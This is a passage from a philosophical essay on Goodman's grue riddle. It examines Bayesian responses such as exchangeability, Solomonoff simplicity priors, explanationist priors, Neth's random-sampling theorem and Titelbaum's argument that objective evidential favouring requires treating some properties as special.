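This protection against grue has a drawback. Suppose that emeralds really change at the fixed point and that someone using Laplace's rule has seen a thousand green ones followed by a hundred blue ones. They will still give the next emerald a probability of about 0.91 of being green, because the rule uses only the totals. Neth raises a similar problem with stones that alternate between green and blue. At some point it seems reasonable to expect the alternation to continue, but no exchangeable prior will lead anyone to expect that.

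Patrick Suppes objects more broadly, in *Learning and Projectibility* (1994), that symmetries like exchangeability hold mainly in controlled experiments, and not in sciences such as geology and meteorology. Animals have to make predictions in changing surroundings, and a creature that ignored the order of events would adapt badly. He adds that grue is no problem for animals, because they never consider it, but that they do face the problem of projecting from the past. His argument seems a good reason not to treat exchangeability as a general rule of learning, but a weaker reason to reject it for emeralds, whose colours we expect to stay the same.

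### Whose symmetry?

Exchangeability is just as easy to define for grue and bleen. A prior is exchangeable in this sense if it gives the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in the order of their grue and bleen emeralds. With enough emeralds, this limits the probability that all are green, just as exchangeability for colours limits the probability that all are grue. The coin-flip prior is exchangeable in both senses. Neth calls it the "Hume point" because, under this prior, observing emeralds doesn't change the probability that later ones are green or grue.

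Earman and Salmon write that "Bayesianism per se does not give the answer" to whether we should project green or grue, any more than it could be used to predict who would win the presidential election of 2000. But they think we can use it to identify the assumptions that a given kind of induction needs.

Skyrms holds that your probabilities, and your idea of what counts as repeating the same experiment, "are up to you". He still rules out some kinds of scepticism. Someone whose beliefs are exchangeable must be certain that the relative frequency will settle down in the long run and that their predictions will approach it, so they cannot consistently be a sceptic about induction. Other symmetries have similar consequences. But as Kenny Easwaran writes in his review of Skyrms's collected essays, *From Zeno to Arbitrage*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, nothing requires anyone's beliefs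 to be exchangeable, and nothing guarantees that green rather than grue is the right property to generalize.

Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, calls this position "capitulation". He wants to know why a person who has seen a hundred black ravens would be irrational to expect a white one, and he thinks an answer that makes the person irrational only from our point of view is a form of scepticism. He offers a practical reason for some symmetry in one's beliefs. A thousand ravens, each black or white, can come in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and no limited creature could store a separate probability for each. With an exchangeable prior, one needs to track only a distribution over possible biases, but a prior that is exchangeable for grue would save just as much memory.

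Skyrms has a good answer to a sceptic who agrees that order is irrelevant but still refuses to expect past frequencies to continue. That answer does not apply to someone who reasons in terms of grue, because they learn from frequencies as readily as we do and so come to expect blue emeralds after the fixed point. If they are making a mistake, it is in which differences of order they treat as irrelevant, and the probability calculus permits their choice as well as ours.

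## Is there a good reason to give grue a lower prior?

The probability calculus permits a prior that favours grue, but there may be good reasons not to hold one. Howson and Urbach wrote that grue hypotheses must have lower priors "for some reason". Philosophers have looked for that reason in the complexity of the all-grue hypothesis, in the coincidence it would involve, and in the way we come across emeralds.

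### Simplicity

All-grue takes longer to state in English than all-green, because we have to mention blue and the fixed point. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", all-grue is the shorter hypothesis. So anyone who gives shorter hypotheses higher priors has to decide which language to measure them in. Sober rejects simplicity as a basic reason for a higher prior, but many people find it a natural one. Computer scientists have a precise version of it.

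In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on the length of computer programs. Write the data as a string x of 0s and 1s. Its prior is then

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely extend another program on the list. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a program that is 20 bits longer counts about a million times less. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to a string of ten 0s. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough to print 0 for ever, whereas a program that prints ten 0s and then only 1s also needs a counter. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, the prior seems to favour all-green over all-grue with the fixed point after the tenth emerald.

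But 0 could instead stand for grue and 1 for bleen. The endless run of 0s then represents all-grue, and the same prior favours that hypothesis. Neth sets this encoding problem aside because the choice of programming language causes the same trouble more directly. If a language had a built-in command for printing ten 0s followed by 1s, the program for that sequence might be shorter than the program for an unbroken run of 0s. (The technical literature uses a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, in place of a programming language.) Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, lists grue among the problems that need more work because of this dependence on the choice of machine. He calls the formal identification of "natural" machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

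Defenders of the theory reply that the choice of language matters less as data come in. With a translator of some fixed length, any universal language can run programs written in any other, so the shortest programs for a string differ in length by at most a constant. All these priors therefore almost certainly converge on the same predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, conclude that the choice is a problem only for short strings. They suggest lengthening such strings by putting prior knowledge in front of them, including all of science if necessary.

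However, there is no limit to how long the translator can be. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves note that for any short string and any finite continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. According to a theorem in *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), the choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data, even a record of all science. Neth adds that the appeal to the long run conflicts with practical use, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior and the computable approximations need not converge. For any computable prior, we can compute a sequence in which no term has a probability above one half, given the terms before it, so each approximation has a pattern that it can't learn. These patterns may differ between two approximations, which may then disagree forever.

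Averaging over all machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an average that includes every universal machine produces the same class of priors as before, and somebody still has to choose the weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that choosing a machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing prior weights for the hypotheses. He also doubts that simplicity plays any role in the theory. Its predictions eventually succeed because every hypothesis in a very wide class gets some positive weight, whether or not we describe those weights in terms of program length. If he is right, asking for a natural machine is another way of asking for the right prior.

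Even a machine that everybody found natural would give some grue hypotheses higher priors than others. A program for all-grue has to specify the point where the pattern breaks, and round numbers have short descriptions. Hutter reports that the universal prior gives a break at position t a probability of at least about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program for the number t. Its predictions are therefore poorer at positions like the millionth emerald than at most positions nearby.

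Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to escape the dependence on language by asking what we can measure. He starts by noting that we can write any theory as Ξ = 0 if we let the new symbol Ξ stand for everything the theory asserts. To exclude such tricks, he compares only formulations that are logically equivalent and let us measure the same things with the same precision. He defines the theory's complexity as the length of the shortest such formulation.

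On his account, a direct measurement gives a value with a convex range of error, one that includes everything between any two of its points. A single reading can show that a room is at 20 ± 1 °C, but not that it is at either 20 or 30. Suppose we first see a green stone so close to the fixed point that our clock can't show whether the point has passed. The range of error is a single box in terms of colour and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue and time, because the stone is grue if the point has not passed and bleen if it has. Scorzato concludes that we cannot measure grue directly as precisely as we measure colour. A grue detector would have to be less accurate or depend on new physical laws with additional quantities, which would make the theory more complex. In practice, too, nobody could classify a green emerald long after the fixed point without a record of when it was first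 seen.

The grue speaker can object that if a device did respond directly to grue, its range of error would form a single box when described in terms of grue but would split when described in terms of green. Scorzato answers that we can choose our basic words but not what our devices measure. That is true, but everything spectrometers have done so far is consistent both with their responding to wavelength and with their responding to wavelength only until the time fixed in grue's definition and to something else afterwards. Expecting them to go on as before is therefore another inductive inference.

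This may not trouble Scorzato, who wants to describe how scientists choose theories and does not "pretend to explain why those decisions must be right". But he also advises Bayesians to drop needlessly complex theories because, he argues, no evidence could favour them over the best ones. This seems wrong for grue, since a blue emerald found after the fixed point would favour all-grue over all-green.

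### Explanation

If all emeralds are grue, the green ones are exactly those that people happened to observe before the fixed point, and every blue one escaped notice until later. Charles Chihara argued in 1981 that this is implausible, given how many emeralds people have found. Roger White wrote in 2005 that such a match seems to call for an explanation, and that we should not expect apparently causally independent properties to be correlated in so many cases. (Both passages appear in Neth's *Random Emeralds*.)

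A grue speaker can find a similar match if all emeralds are green, since the grue ones are then exactly those that people observed before the fixed point. We don't find this match striking because we think an emerald's grueness depends on when people observe it, while its colour does not. The argument from coincidence therefore depends on a prior view about which properties are independent of observation.

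In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer uses explanation differently. Giving each possibility equal weight leads to different priors depending on how we divide up the possibilities, so he proposes dividing them at the most basic level of explanation. In one of his examples, somebody draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we give equal weight to its two states, but 1/3 if we give equal weight to the three colours. The draw explains the state of the lamp, so Huemer chooses 1/3, which seems right.

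He then considers a process that produces outcome A with some unknown chance c on every trial. The chance explains the outcomes, so he spreads probability evenly over the values of c from 0 to 1, not over the possible sequences. After i As in a row, the probability of another is

∫ cⁱ⁺¹ dc / ∫ cⁱ dc = (i + 1)/(i + 2)

which is Laplace's rule. The argument needs laws of nature that govern events. If laws only summarize what happens, as David Lewis thought, then the events are more basic than the chances, and Huemer accepts that we should spread probability evenly over the sequences, so that no run of As would change what we expect next.

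Huemer sets "grue-like" predicates aside at the start, so he does not claim to solve Goodman's riddle. But his calculation works for any outcome A, including "the emerald is grue". To exclude this outcome, he would have to show that a constant chance of being green is more basic than a constant chance of being grue. Chemistry might support this, but a prior that is supposed to precede all evidence cannot rely on chemistry.

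The choice can matter a great deal. Because Laplace's rule gives every universal law a probability of zero, Huemer considers giving 1/4 to the law that A always happens, 1/4 to the law that it never does, and spreading the remaining 1/2 evenly over the possible chances of A. After one A, the probability of another is then 5/6. He finds this figure hard to believe and suggests ways to lower it. If someone used this prior for grue, defined so that the switch from green to blue comes after the first emerald, then after seeing one green emerald they would be about 83% sure that the next was blue.

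### Random sampling

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth turns the idea of a coincidence into a theorem. He thinks that grue puzzles us because the problem seems to arise even in the best case for induction. If a shady broker who also sells bets on the next stone's colour picks the emeralds, it is no paradox that we can't predict it. Nor is it one if green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and lie nearer the surface. Neth describes the best case by two conditions on the observer's prior:

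- Sampling is random, meaning that every order in which we might observe the emeralds is equally probable.
- Green is observation-independent, meaning that which emeralds are green is probabilistically independent of the order in which we observe them.

Suppose we will observe n emeralds, of which k are green. By the two conditions, all n! orders remain equally probable whichever k stones these are. A particular pattern of colours, such as all the green stones first, can arise from k!(n − k)! of the orders, because we can shuffle the green stones among themselves and the blue ones likewise. Its probability is therefore

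k!(n − k)!/n! = 1/(n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k places out of n. Every other pattern with k green stones has the same probability, so the prior is exchangeable for green. All-grue with the fixed point after the kth emerald is one of these patterns, which gives

P(all-grue) = P(exactly k green)/(n choose k) ≤ 1/(n choose k)

If the fixed point comes after the fifth of ten emeralds, the prior of all-grue is at most 1/252. With twenty emeralds the limit is 1/15,504, and with fifty it is about one in two million. All-green has no such limit, because there is only one pattern in which every stone is green.

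A grue speaker can give the same argument with "green" and "grue" swapped. If sampling is random and grue is observation-independent, the prior is exchangeable for grue, and the limit of 1/252 applies to all-green instead.

Neth replies that random sampling does not require exchangeability for grue. If there are two emeralds, one before the fixed point and one after it, "grue, then bleen" means that both are green, and "bleen, then grue" means that both are blue. Exchangeability for grue would therefore force P(both green) = P(both blue), yet we can sample at random from emeralds that we think are probably blue. If we give 0.4 to both being green and 0.6 to both being blue, learning that a particular stone is grue raises the probability that it comes second from 0.5 to 0.6, because the stone is probably blue and a blue stone is grue only if it comes second. Learning that the stone is green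 would leave that probability at 0.5.

This example also has a mirror image. The third column of the table gives Neth's probabilities, and the fourth gives those of someone who expects emeralds to be alike in whether they are grue.

| Colours in order | In grue terms | Expects the same colour | Expects the same grueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, green | grue, bleen | 0.4 | 0 |
| Blue, blue | bleen, grue | 0.6 | 0 |
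| Green, blue | grue, grue | 0 | 0.6 |
| Blue, green | bleen, bleen | 0 | 0.4 |

The second person can also treat both orders of observation as equally probable, and so samples at random by Neth's definition. For them, learning that a stone is grue doesn't change the probability that it comes first, but learning that it is green raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Random sampling therefore doesn't favour green over grue until we also assume that green is the observation-independent property.

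Neth anticipates this position and thinks it implausible, because anyone who holds it must believe that a stone's colour carries information about when a random draw will pick it. He compares this to believing in magic. He also argues that the disagreement is not about words, since observation-independence depends on a person's probabilities, not their definitions. Someone could speak the grue language all their life and still treat green as the independent property. This is an advantage over the appeal to simplicity, where changing the vocabulary was enough to reverse the conclusion.

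### What the limit leaves open

A limit on the prior of all-grue does not make all-green more probable. Someone who treats the colours of four emeralds as fair coin flips satisfies both of Neth's conditions and gives every sequence a probability of 1/16, including all-green and all-grue. Neth states exactly when an exchangeable prior favours all-green:

P(all n green) > P(exactly k green)/(n choose k)

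For the coin-flip prior, with the fixed point after the second emerald, both sides of the condition are 1/16. With more emeralds, the condition is usually easy to meet. Suppose you are 99% sure that exactly five out of ten emeralds are green, and give the other 1% to all ten being green. All-green still has the higher prior, at 0.01, compared with 0.99/252, or about 0.004, for all-grue. But if you are certain that exactly five are green, all-green has a prior of zero, and after seeing five green emeralds you can validly infer that the other five must be blue.

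It is also unclear how far the two conditions apply to real emeralds. Nobody can observe an emerald this year if a laboratory will only grow it next year, so not every order of observation is equally probable. Somebody who takes seriously the possibility that emeralds will turn blue at the fixed point does not think a stone's observed colour is independent of when it is observed. This person's prior does not meet the second condition, and Neth's theorem gives them no reason to change it.

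Neth restricts his claim to the best case and thinks we may use substantive assumptions against grue without answering every sceptic. He leaves open why we should believe that green is observation-independent. He writes that perhaps there are no objective grounds for such beliefs and holding them is "just how we roll".

### Which properties are special?

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that any objective account of evidence needs a starting point of this kind. Suppose evidence can favour one hypothesis over another regardless of who is judging. Most everyday inferences aren't deductions, so this must sometimes happen when the evidence and the hypotheses are logically independent. Suppose also that this favouring relation treats all properties alike. Then if swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence the same, the evidence favours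 neither.

Titelbaum proves that these two requirements are inconsistent. For any evidence and any pair of hypotheses with no special logical connections, he can construct a language that allows such an exchange. In the emerald case, we exchange "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen". The report that all emeralds observed before the fixed point were green keeps its content, but next-green and next-grue change places. An objective relation that favours next-green must therefore treat green as special before any evidence comes in.

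The same theorem would apply to any method of learning from experience which properties are special, because the method would have to assess hypotheses in light of evidence. A word's record of use doesn't settle which properties are special. In Lavoisier's time "phlogiston" was the established term and "oxygen" was new, and chemists had to find out which belonged in a good theory.

This applies to all the proposals above. Program-length priors require a special language, Huemer's proposal requires a special kind of chance, and Neth's requires a property independent of observation.

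A rationalist can answer that we know *a priori* which properties are special. Titelbaum finds it implausible that we have this ability. Some projectible predicates look as contrived as grue. For example, "at home" picked out three different places while Titelbaum was in graduate school, yet anyone could safely predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. Conversely, Aristotelian physicists held for centuries that objects naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it. Newton and others had to discover that the same laws hold in both places.

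An externalist can say that evidence does favour some hypotheses over others, but that outside deductive cases we can never tell when it does. Titelbaum admits he cannot refute this, but he finds it hard to believe, because the Copernicans could tell that the evidence favoured their theory over the Ptolemaic one even though they were wrong about many of the fundamental properties in astronomy.

Titelbaum prefers subjectivism, the view that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to some further feature of the person, such as their language or their prior. Subjective Bayesianism is one example. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and must disagree if their priors differ in certain ways. Somebody with a grue-based prior would then be right, relative to that prior, to expect blue emeralds. Neth calls his own view of exchangeability objective because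 he derives it from constraints on priors, whereas subjective Bayesians treat it as a personal judgement. But if we believe in observation-independence only because we happen to reason that way, people who reason differently have no reason to accept the constraint, and his position is close to Titelbaum's.
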